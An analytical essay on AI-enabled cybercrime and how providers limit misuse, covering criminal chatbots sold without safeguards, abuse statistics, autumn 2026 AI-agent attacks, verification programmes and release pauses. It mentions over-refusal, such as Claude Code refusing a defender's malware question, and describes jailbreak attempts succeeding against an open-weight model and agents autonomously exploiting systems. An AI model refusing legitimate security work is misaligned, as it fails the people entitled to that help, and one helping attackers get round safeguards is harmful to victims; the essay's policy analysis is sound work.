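Misuse can grow after a company introduces a free trial even if no novice becomes an attacker, because existing offenders can do more for less money. The average trial user is therefore a poor guide to the risk, since a trial that attracts a million harmless people might still save a professional criminal a lot of money. Limits on each account do little to prevent this, as Midjourney found with its free trial.

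### Criminal chatbots sold like ordinary software

Some criminals avoid the big companies' safeguards by using chatbots that sellers advertise as having none. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied two of them in late 2025. Much of their marketing resembles that of ordinary office software. One has a web page with buttons to start a free trial and join the community. It costs $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for life, and buyers can also get the source code. The lifetime price is less than five monthly payments, which suggests the sellers don't expect customers to stay long.

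The other chatbot is free and greets users in cute internet slang. Unit 42's researchers often had it running in under five minutes. Mainstream companies also combine free access, simple set-up and a friendly manner when they want a wider audience.

Neither chatbot seems to have attracted many people. The paid one's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers. The free one's developer claimed more than 500 registered users, with several hundred active each week, and its Telegram channel had 180 members in early November. Some of these people were probably security researchers, journalists or just curious, but the figures would not include anyone running a copy made from the source code.

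Unit 42's researchers got fluent phishing messages, ransom notes and working malicious scripts from such chatbots, though they called some of the code rudimentary. Unit 42 argues that the chatbots let novices launch operations that once required a knowledgeable hacker. Its tests support a weaker conclusion, because the researchers didn't test whether a novice could use any of this output to break into a defended system, which is the harder part.

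The paid chatbot's developers won't say whether they trained their own model or bypassed the safeguards on someone else's. If they bypassed safeguards, their customers are paying for that workaround, and the service could get worse whenever the original provider improves its safeguards.

The existence of a paid market is weak evidence that mainstream safeguards inconvenience some criminals. If ordinary chatbots readily gave the same help, criminals would have less reason to pay $50 a month for one that promises never to refuse. But some buyers may not know what ordinary chatbots will do, and sellers have good reason to exaggerate.

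### Abuse reports before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI's free release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 gave people around the world access to a capable chatbot at the same time. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for a change in reported abuse around that date. They used AbuseIPDB, where website managers and security systems report internet addresses that have attacked them, and Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency scams.

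Their method, an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the weeks before an event and another to the weeks after it:

reports(t) = b0 + b1 × t + b2 × after(t) + b3 × weeks since launch(t) + error

*b1* is the weekly trend before the launch, *b2* is the jump at the launch, and *b3* is the change in the trend afterwards. The variable *after* is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. In the table, the weekly level just before the launch is calculated from the published estimates.

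| | Reported internet addresses | Cryptocurrency scam reports |
|---|---|---|
| Data begin | January 2022 | January 2021 |
| Data end | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Weekly level just before launch | About 4.6 million | About 950 |
| Jump at launch | 1.12 million (24%) | 722 (76%) |
| 95% confidence interval for the jump | 0.63 to 1.61 million | 416 to 1,028 |
| Change in weekly trend afterwards | −16,670 (not significant) | +10 |

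The amount of abuse in one week tends to be close to the amount the week before, which can make the results of a simple analysis look more certain than they are. Luu and Samuel therefore repeated their analysis with a model that accounts for this. Both jumps remained statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the jump in scam reports widened to 58–1,342 reports a week. The faster growth in scam reports after the launch was no longer significant.

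The jumps may be real, but the evidence that ChatGPT caused them is weak. The researchers had no comparison series, unlike Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro in their study of sexual fakes. Luu and Samuel tested only one rival explanation, the price of Bitcoin, which might draw in both investors and scammers.

The increase in reports could have other causes. Organisations can connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB, so a few large ones joining could greatly increase the number of reports even if attacks did not increase. FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, had collapsed less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, which may have prompted both new scams and more reporting of old ones. Changes at either website could also have affected the number of reports.

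It would also be surprising if criminals had changed their methods so quickly. The equation allows only for a sudden step on the launch date, so a rise that began a few weeks earlier or later would also appear as a step on that date. Luu and Samuel could have repeated the test with dates on which nothing happened, to see how often a jump of this size appears by chance.

The fitted lines for scam reports add up to about 164,000 over the whole period, although the researchers collected 281,115. Such lines should add up to the same total as the data behind them. The weekly analysis therefore seems to have left out many reports, and the paper doesn't explain why.

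Even a proven effect wouldn't show that ChatGPT brought in new offenders, because one attacker can use thousands of internet addresses and one scammer can prompt hundreds of reports. Luu and Samuel themselves urge caution about cause and effect.

### Accounts from people who fight abuse

For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held workshops with the professionals mentioned earlier who expect easier tools to bring in more offenders. Between March 2024 and January 2025, 43 specialists from 15 countries each attended one of five six-hour sessions on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, or violent extremism.

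A scams specialist predicted that some people who had never been fraudsters would notice how easy fraud had become and think, "Why don't I just do it?" Easy tools would then tempt new people into fraud as well as help existing criminals work faster. This is only a prediction, but it resembles the way ordinary users copied each other's requests to Grok.

Participants had also seen the volume of abuse grow. A child safety specialist said that reports were sometimes rising by a couple of hundred per cent a year while staff and budgets stayed the same. That could mean more offenders or more output from each one. Participants described a scammer who once messaged a few victims by hand and could now supervise many chatbots doing the same, so messages might multiply without any increase in the number of scammers.

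A specialist in hate and harassment also said that abusers had started with commercial chatbots and moved to open-weight models as the commercial ones added safeguards. If that is common, misuse will fall in a company's own records while some of it continues elsewhere.

The workshops were a good way to learn what experienced people had noticed, but they can't measure how common any of it was. Each subject had only one group of 8 to 10 people. Google hosted the sessions and employed four of the five researchers, who acknowledge that the design may have influenced what participants said. The last workshop also took place before Anthropic and OpenAI began offering coding agents to office workers.

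### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were using programs that direct AI agents through a series of hacking tasks, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Security professionals built these programs to test their own organisations' defences. The rise coincided with the release in 2026 of several such programs that anyone can download for free, according to UA.News in *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*.

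This is the clearest case in hacking of a free tool spreading beyond its intended users. But attackers also had access to better and cheaper AI models during the same months, and nobody has separated their effects from the tool's.

The programs supply much of what the espionage group had to build for itself in 2025. Attackers combined them with cheap open-weight models or with access to commercial models that other criminals resell illegally, so a paywall at OpenAI or Anthropic would do little to stop them.

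The NCSC judged that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". The tools changed the speed, persistence and cost of attacks. An agent can keep testing for every possible weakness, and it adjusts immediately after each failure. The attacks caused outages and some intruders got into systems, but the agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The tools are also noisy, so defenders can spot them easily for now. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists default passwords and badly configured systems among the exploited weaknesses.

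The NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws. It was right about the direction, though many of the autumn attacks relied on more basic mistakes than leaving a known flaw unpatched.

The judgement that the attacks weren't novel is reassuring for well-run organisations, but it doesn't show whether novices carried them out. A "typical threat actor" already knows how to attack, so a tool that adds nothing to that person's abilities could still give a beginner new ones. The NCSC didn't say how skilled the attackers were.

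Individual cases leave the same doubt about the user's skill. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told CyberScoop about an attacker who gave an AI agent very basic instructions for breaking into a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. The instructions could have come from a beginner, or from an expert who saw no need to write more.

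A ransomware case from the summer looks more like the work of an inexperienced attacker. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that an AI agent rewrote its own attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. An expert at Sysdig, the security company that found the case, said that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same. The attacker might never get paid, because the AI may have made up the payment address, but the victim's data was still lost because it was encrypted in a way that ruled out recovery.

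The size of the autumn rise is also unknown, because the NCSC's warning gave no count. In the year to the end of August 2026 the agency received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. That year ended just before the rise began, so its figures will be a useful baseline for next year's, although publicity about AI attacks may prompt more organisations to report. The security firm Infrawatch counted 8,105 internet-connected machines running these programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine. An unknown number of those machines are used by professionals to test defences, as the programs' makers intended.

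## Safeguards on access and on use

Providers can try to prevent misuse by limiting who can use a capability and how much, through delayed releases, identity checks, weaker free plans and usage limits. They can also respond to what people ask the tool to do, through refusals, misuse classifiers and account bans. Large AI companies combine both kinds of safeguard, because someone who passes an identity check can still make a harmful request, and a filter that treats all users alike will block many harmless requests.

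### Limits on who gets a capability

Before releasing a capable model to the public, a developer can hold it back or give it only to a few organisations while it tests how the model could be misused and builds safeguards. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which can find software flaws and write working attacks on them, in February 2026. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), it made none of them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking.

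Delaying a model's public release withholds it from everyone who would have used it well. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that public release is usually better than waiting, partly because a delay can concentrate power, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. It makes an exception for people who care mainly about misuse over the next few weeks or months, the risk that free access raises most directly.

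Companies can limit a free plan by leaving out some features or models. This most affects people who can't afford to pay, though few of them will miss a specialised feature. The closest thing to a measured effect comes from Grok. Its public output of sexualised images fell by about 78 per cent after X began to charge, but other pressures on the company were also growing.

A usage limit caps how much each account can do in a given period. This slows down large-scale attacks, but it also restricts legitimate users with heavy workloads. No provider seems to have published how its limits affect misuse. Limits matter less when a rival model is cheap. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 on Anthropic's Opus models, compared with $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro,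 two Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek's model got less far into the attack, but 70 attempts with it would cost about the same as one with Opus.

For an identity check, the user typically photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a live selfie, and the provider links the result to the account. This makes the user easier to trace and a ban harder to evade, but it can't reveal what the user intends. Verified access adds questions about the person's work and gives broader access to those who qualify.

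### Checks on what people ask for

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Refusals slowed participants in RAND's hacking trial, but nobody has measured how many criminals give up because of them.

Misuse classifiers are separate from the model, so a user has to get past both the model's training and the classifier. Anthropic's plan for blocking help with biological weapons uses fast classifiers during the conversation and more powerful ones afterwards to look for signs of evasion. The plan is based on the assumption that an attacker would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so catching the attacker a day late still cuts off most of the help. That reasoning is much weaker for a fake nude or a short malicious script, where a single answer may be all the user wants.

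Even an accurate classifier blocks many legitimate requests when misuse is rare. Suppose a coding agent receives 1 million security-related requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others stops 950 malicious requests and 9,990 legitimate ones. More than nine in ten of the blocked requests are legitimate. If verified professionals make half of the legitimate requests and the provider lifts the filter for them, the number of legitimate requests blocked falls to about 5,000. The classifier still catches 950 malicious requests if no malicious requests come from verified accounts.

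Security workers do run into these blocks. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude Code refused to help explain a malicious program that targeted Claude Code itself. This is one person's account, partly from memory, but the problem is inherent in security work because defenders studying an attack ask many of the same questions as attackers.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) contains the best published comparison of safeguards. The researchers simulated simple attempts to get round them, which succeeded between 64 and 100 per cent of the time on GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model, and never on Claude models with Anthropic's safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which had ample opportunity to fix such weaknesses in its own products beforehand. Still, a gap this wide is good evidence that safeguards during use can stop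 unsophisticated attempts. The study didn't measure how often real criminals fail, or how a more patient attacker would do.

Companies usually ban accounts as a last step, after automated systems or investigators notice suspicious activity and staff review it. Honest users can be wrongly banned, and the company keeps and sometimes reads their conversations. The 832 accounts Anthropic banned show that it catches people, but it has not reported how many of them came back or moved to another model. Bans also work poorly where new accounts are free, as companies that offer trials have found.

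### Anthropic's access for security workers

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations, selected by Anthropic, that secure critical software. It later added 150 more, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*.

Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 broadly available to the public but blocked dual-use security work, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's verification scheme, explains that no user can unlock help with ransomware or mass data theft, which have almost no defensive use, but that verified users can unlock work such as exploiting a flaw, which a defender might do to prove that the flaw is real.

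The *Cyber Verification Program* unlocks this work. Until October 2026 it had one level of access and didn't cover Mythos. It now has three, all of which include Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations whose testers attack systems with permission | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids |
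| Work unlocked | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | The riskiest authorised tests |
| Plans | All paid plans | Enterprise plans and direct software access | Enterprise plans and direct software access |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

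Individuals must provide a government photo ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number and promise to follow certain security practices. For Red Team Access, they also need evidence of expertise, such as a recognised accreditation. A small testing firm without an accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with suitable certificates and show recent work for a client. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together.

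Anthropic bans even approved users, at every access level, from extortion, election interference, attacks that knock services offline and mass destruction of data. It also requires most members to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, and warns that some permitted work will still be blocked.

People outside the programme can still ask Claude to review code, fix known flaws and sort through security alerts. An office worker using Cowork would probably never notice the restriction, but a student learning to hack legally would notice it quickly, as would a hobbyist on the Free plan, which doesn't include the programme.

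Defense Access probably relies less on judging each applicant's character than on having their name and a record of what they did, since two days is a short time to investigate anyone. This fits the theory that traceability deters misuse, though the behaviour of Grok's paying users gave that theory little support.

In August 2026 Anthropic began letting security companies build Mythos 5 into their products, where it works in the background on a fixed task. A hospital's IT team might receive a suggested fix for a flaw, but cannot tell the model to attack something. This is probably the most promising of the designs for non-expert users, because they get the useful result without access to the dangerous capability. It only works where a provider can define the task in advance, which rules out a general coding agent.

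### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI runs a similar scheme, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026 the company was expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme is now part of a security product called Daybreak, and OpenAI offers two levels of trusted access.

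Daybreak Blue gives approved individuals and organisations fewer refusals on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, and it also unlocks models built for security work, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber requires an additional, separate approval. The looser setting is off by default, so members must switch it on. Everyone else keeps the standard safeguards, which OpenAI says suit secure programming, code review and patching.

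A verified individual with a $20 Claude plan can apply for looser safeguards on Mythos 5.2, though using Mythos on that plan costs extra. An individual with Daybreak Blue, by contrast, gets the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and can't apply for Red. OpenAI also requires more account security. Its individual members must be adults with an eligible paid plan, pass an identity check and have a physical security key that meets a technical standard.

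Neither company seems to have published how many applicants it rejected, how many verified members it later caught misusing a model, or how attackers responded. OpenAI's security models refuse approved researchers far less often, which shows that the programme helps the people it lets in, but the public has no data on whether it keeps dangerous people out.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the general release of new frontier models, the most capable a company can build, until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The pause applies to both paying and free users.

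News reports often conflated this with a separate announcement that Anthropic would start training its next model at least six weeks late. That delay is meant to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people want) and has little to do with who can buy the current models. Anthropic had kept updating its Mythos and Fable models in the months before the announcement, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its customers therefore already had very capable tools when the pause became public.

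In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how well it tests them. If he is right, waiting for better filters lowers the risk directly, but the pause is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. Anthropic decides for itself when its filters are good enough, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

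### The open-weight objection

Critics of such limits can point out that restricting one company's product achieves little if anyone can download an equally capable model a few months later and run it outside its developer's control. The restrictions would then burden honest customers, and attackers would only have to wait.

AISI has measured how long open-weight models take to match the hacking ability of closed ones. It gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones for experts with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran the models in simulated company networks, where an attack takes many steps, and GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7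 months behind on hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The estimate is good evidence that the gap is short, but AISI compared only two recent open-weight models. It considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, and the networks also had no active defenders. The comparison ended before any open-weight model had matched Mythos, and AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether one would.

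On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the model's files for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's researchers later found that, like Mythos Preview, the model could build complete attacks on its own.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a model of roughly Mythos's hacking ability |
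|---|---|
| February | Anthropic, internally |
| April | Glasswing partners; OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comes close in tests |
| June | The public, with Anthropic's blocks on dual-use security work |
| Late August | Anyone able to run or rent GLM-5.3 |

Glasswing's partners therefore had about four months before a comparable model was free to download. Anthropic had expected such models to become more common within 6 to 12 months, so the head start was shorter than planned. A rival closed model, GPT-5.5, arrived even sooner. In AISI's tests it completed a 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). With so few runs, that difference could easily be chance.

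Z.ai's own restriction was also brief, ending once the model's files were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested the model with security partners for two weeks, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require registration for as long as someone uses their strongest security models. Criminals take an interest in such releases. A security consultant told Axios, in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing GLM-5.2 in the month it came out.

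### What a delay can still achieve

One reply is that a few months are valuable if defenders use them. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which is evidence that they did. But a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it and users install the fix, and the count doesn't include fixes or installations.

An invented example shows what a shorter gap costs. Suppose that defenders fix 20 per cent of the remaining serious flaws each month. The share they have fixed after *m* months is:

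share fixed = 1 − 0.8^m

Defenders have fixed 59 per cent of the flaws after 4 months, 79 per cent after 7 months and 89 per cent after 10 months. Cutting their head start from 10 months to 4 therefore nearly quadruples the share of flaws left for attackers, from 11 to 41 per cent. A four-month head start still lets defenders fix more than half of the flaws before attackers can use them. The benefit depends almost entirely on how fast defenders work, which access rules don't control.

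A head start for defenders also helps most against new kinds of attack, but the attackers of autumn 2026 mostly exploited basic mistakes. AI-assisted attacks began to rise in September, soon after GLM-5.3's files were released, but free attack programs were spreading at the same time, so the timing is weak evidence that the model contributed.

Most non-experts take whichever tool is easiest to find. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. At one byte each, they would fill 320 gigabytes of memory, many times what an ordinary laptop has, so someone who wants to use it must rent powerful computers or find a company that runs it. A person who opens ChatGPT for help with a budget, notices the coding agent and starts to experiment is unlikely to do either.

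There is a fair amount of evidence for this reply, but it is indirect. Defaults changed how people saved for retirement, Grok produced far more undressing images than specialised sites that had existed for years, and the criminal chatbots that Unit 42 studied had only hundreds of users. No study has counted how many people switched to an open-weight model after a provider blocked them.

The reply is also weaker than it looks, because one skilled person can make an open-weight model easy for many others to use. Most people who requested fake images on 4chan relied on a few makers to do the technical work. The attack programs of autumn 2026 played a similar role in hacking. Restrictions on commercial tools are therefore most likely to stop impulsive or careless newcomers, and least likely to stop anyone who knows where to find ready-made help.

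AISI's measurements support the objection's claim about timing, at least for hacking. They don't show that restrictions achieve little, because that depends on what blocked users do next. Free tools for voice cloning and undressing are already good enough to do harm, so delaying the next model gains almost nothing there, and safeguards during use matter more.

### The pull towards a wide free offer

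Companies have good reason to make their products free and easy to find, because a free user may later subscribe, recommend the tool to an employer or not become a rival's customer. OpenAI also favors wide access on principle, saying its approach includes making its tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse, according to PYMNTS. Each extra check drives away some honest users, and running misuse classifiers on free accounts costs money that those accounts don't bring in.

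Amodei says that holding back Mythos probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months, and that competitors sometimes promote their own products by pointing to Anthropic's strict biological safeguards. He was defending the company's record against a critic, so he had reason to stress these disadvantages. His claims still fit what happened in July, when OpenAI's news of its growing user numbers prompted Anthropic to raise its own limits within hours.

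Investors don't always react badly to safety delays. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delays, eleven days after the company's stock market debut. This is weak evidence, because other news may have moved the price that day.

Commercial pressure probably affects which safeguards a company picks. A filter that blocks one request in a thousand drives away few users, whereas an identity check for everyone would drive away more. OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept their main products open to everyone and required identity checks only for specialised security work. This is also a sensible way to limit the burden on honest users, so it's unclear from their choice which motive mattered more.

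### Objections to identity checks

Identity checks create a privacy risk. A provider, or a company it hires, handles copies of people's passports and pictures of their faces, and a thief who stole them could impersonate those people. The risk is greater for security workers, whose conversations may describe weaknesses in an employer's systems. Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data, which helps it catch misuse but also gives an intruder more to steal. A researcher who exposes government spyware may not want any company to link their name to their work.

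The checks also favour people who have money, documents and credentials. Both programmes exclude free users. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have to pay for a subscription and, at OpenAI, a security key before finding out whether the company will approve them. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI turns away anyone under 18, including teenagers who are learning security legitimately. Anthropic's $35 million in credits for securing open-source software reduces the cost for some projects but doesn't remove the other barriers.

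Verification mistakes can be hard to undo. OpenAI admitted that a technical error in its verification process had led it to remove some Daybreak Blue members' access. It apologised and told them to apply again, but did not promise approval. Its support staff can't overrule a failed identity check or explain why it failed. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

How serious these objections are depends on what the provider would do without verification. If it would otherwise block the work for everybody, identity checks give some people access they would not have had, and those who fail are no worse off. If it would otherwise allow the work freely, the checks take access away from those who fail. The case for verified access is strongest when a capability is too dangerous to offer to everyone but useful to a group that the provider can recognise. It is much weaker for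 ordinary features, where an identity check would exclude millions of harmless people to inconvenience a few who intend harm.

### Binding and voluntary rules

Most of these safeguards are voluntary. Anthropic could end its pause, and OpenAI could drop the separate approval it requires for GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic and several other leading companies have also signed an agreement with President Trump to police their own models, according to Scripps News. Such promises can spread good practice quickly, but a company that breaks one mainly risks its reputation.

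*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that US states have gone furthest in making rules that bind AI developers. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It doesn't require them to verify users or keep particular features off free plans. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but leaves them considerable choice about how. More specific limits, such as the Clearview settlement and the laws on fake intimate images, apply to narrower tools.

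Even a binding duty can have little effect if the company writes its own standard. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another as its own policy. He sees this as a sign that companies can prepare one document for the law and follow another in practice. He also doubts that lawmakers could define a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game. The legal document may not be weaker, but regulators would need their own tests to find out.

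Amodei wants the rules to become mandatory. In June he argued that the government should block dangerous AI and that Trump's executive order should require testing for risks including hacking and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under the law he outlined in November, regulators could block a model at any stage, including training, internal use and release, if it posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed every rule. That would matter for free products, because a company could have to defend giving a risky capability to people it knew nothing about.

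Congress has passed no such law. Its members are still arguing about whether a federal law should override the states' rules, and Amodei opposes overriding them for most safety regulation. His proposal would cover only the companies that build the most advanced models, so it would leave out the small firms that build undressing apps and voice cloners on other companies' models. As a US law, it would also do little about an open-weight model that a Chinese company had already released. Amodei pairs it with tighter controls on China's access to chips and data centres.
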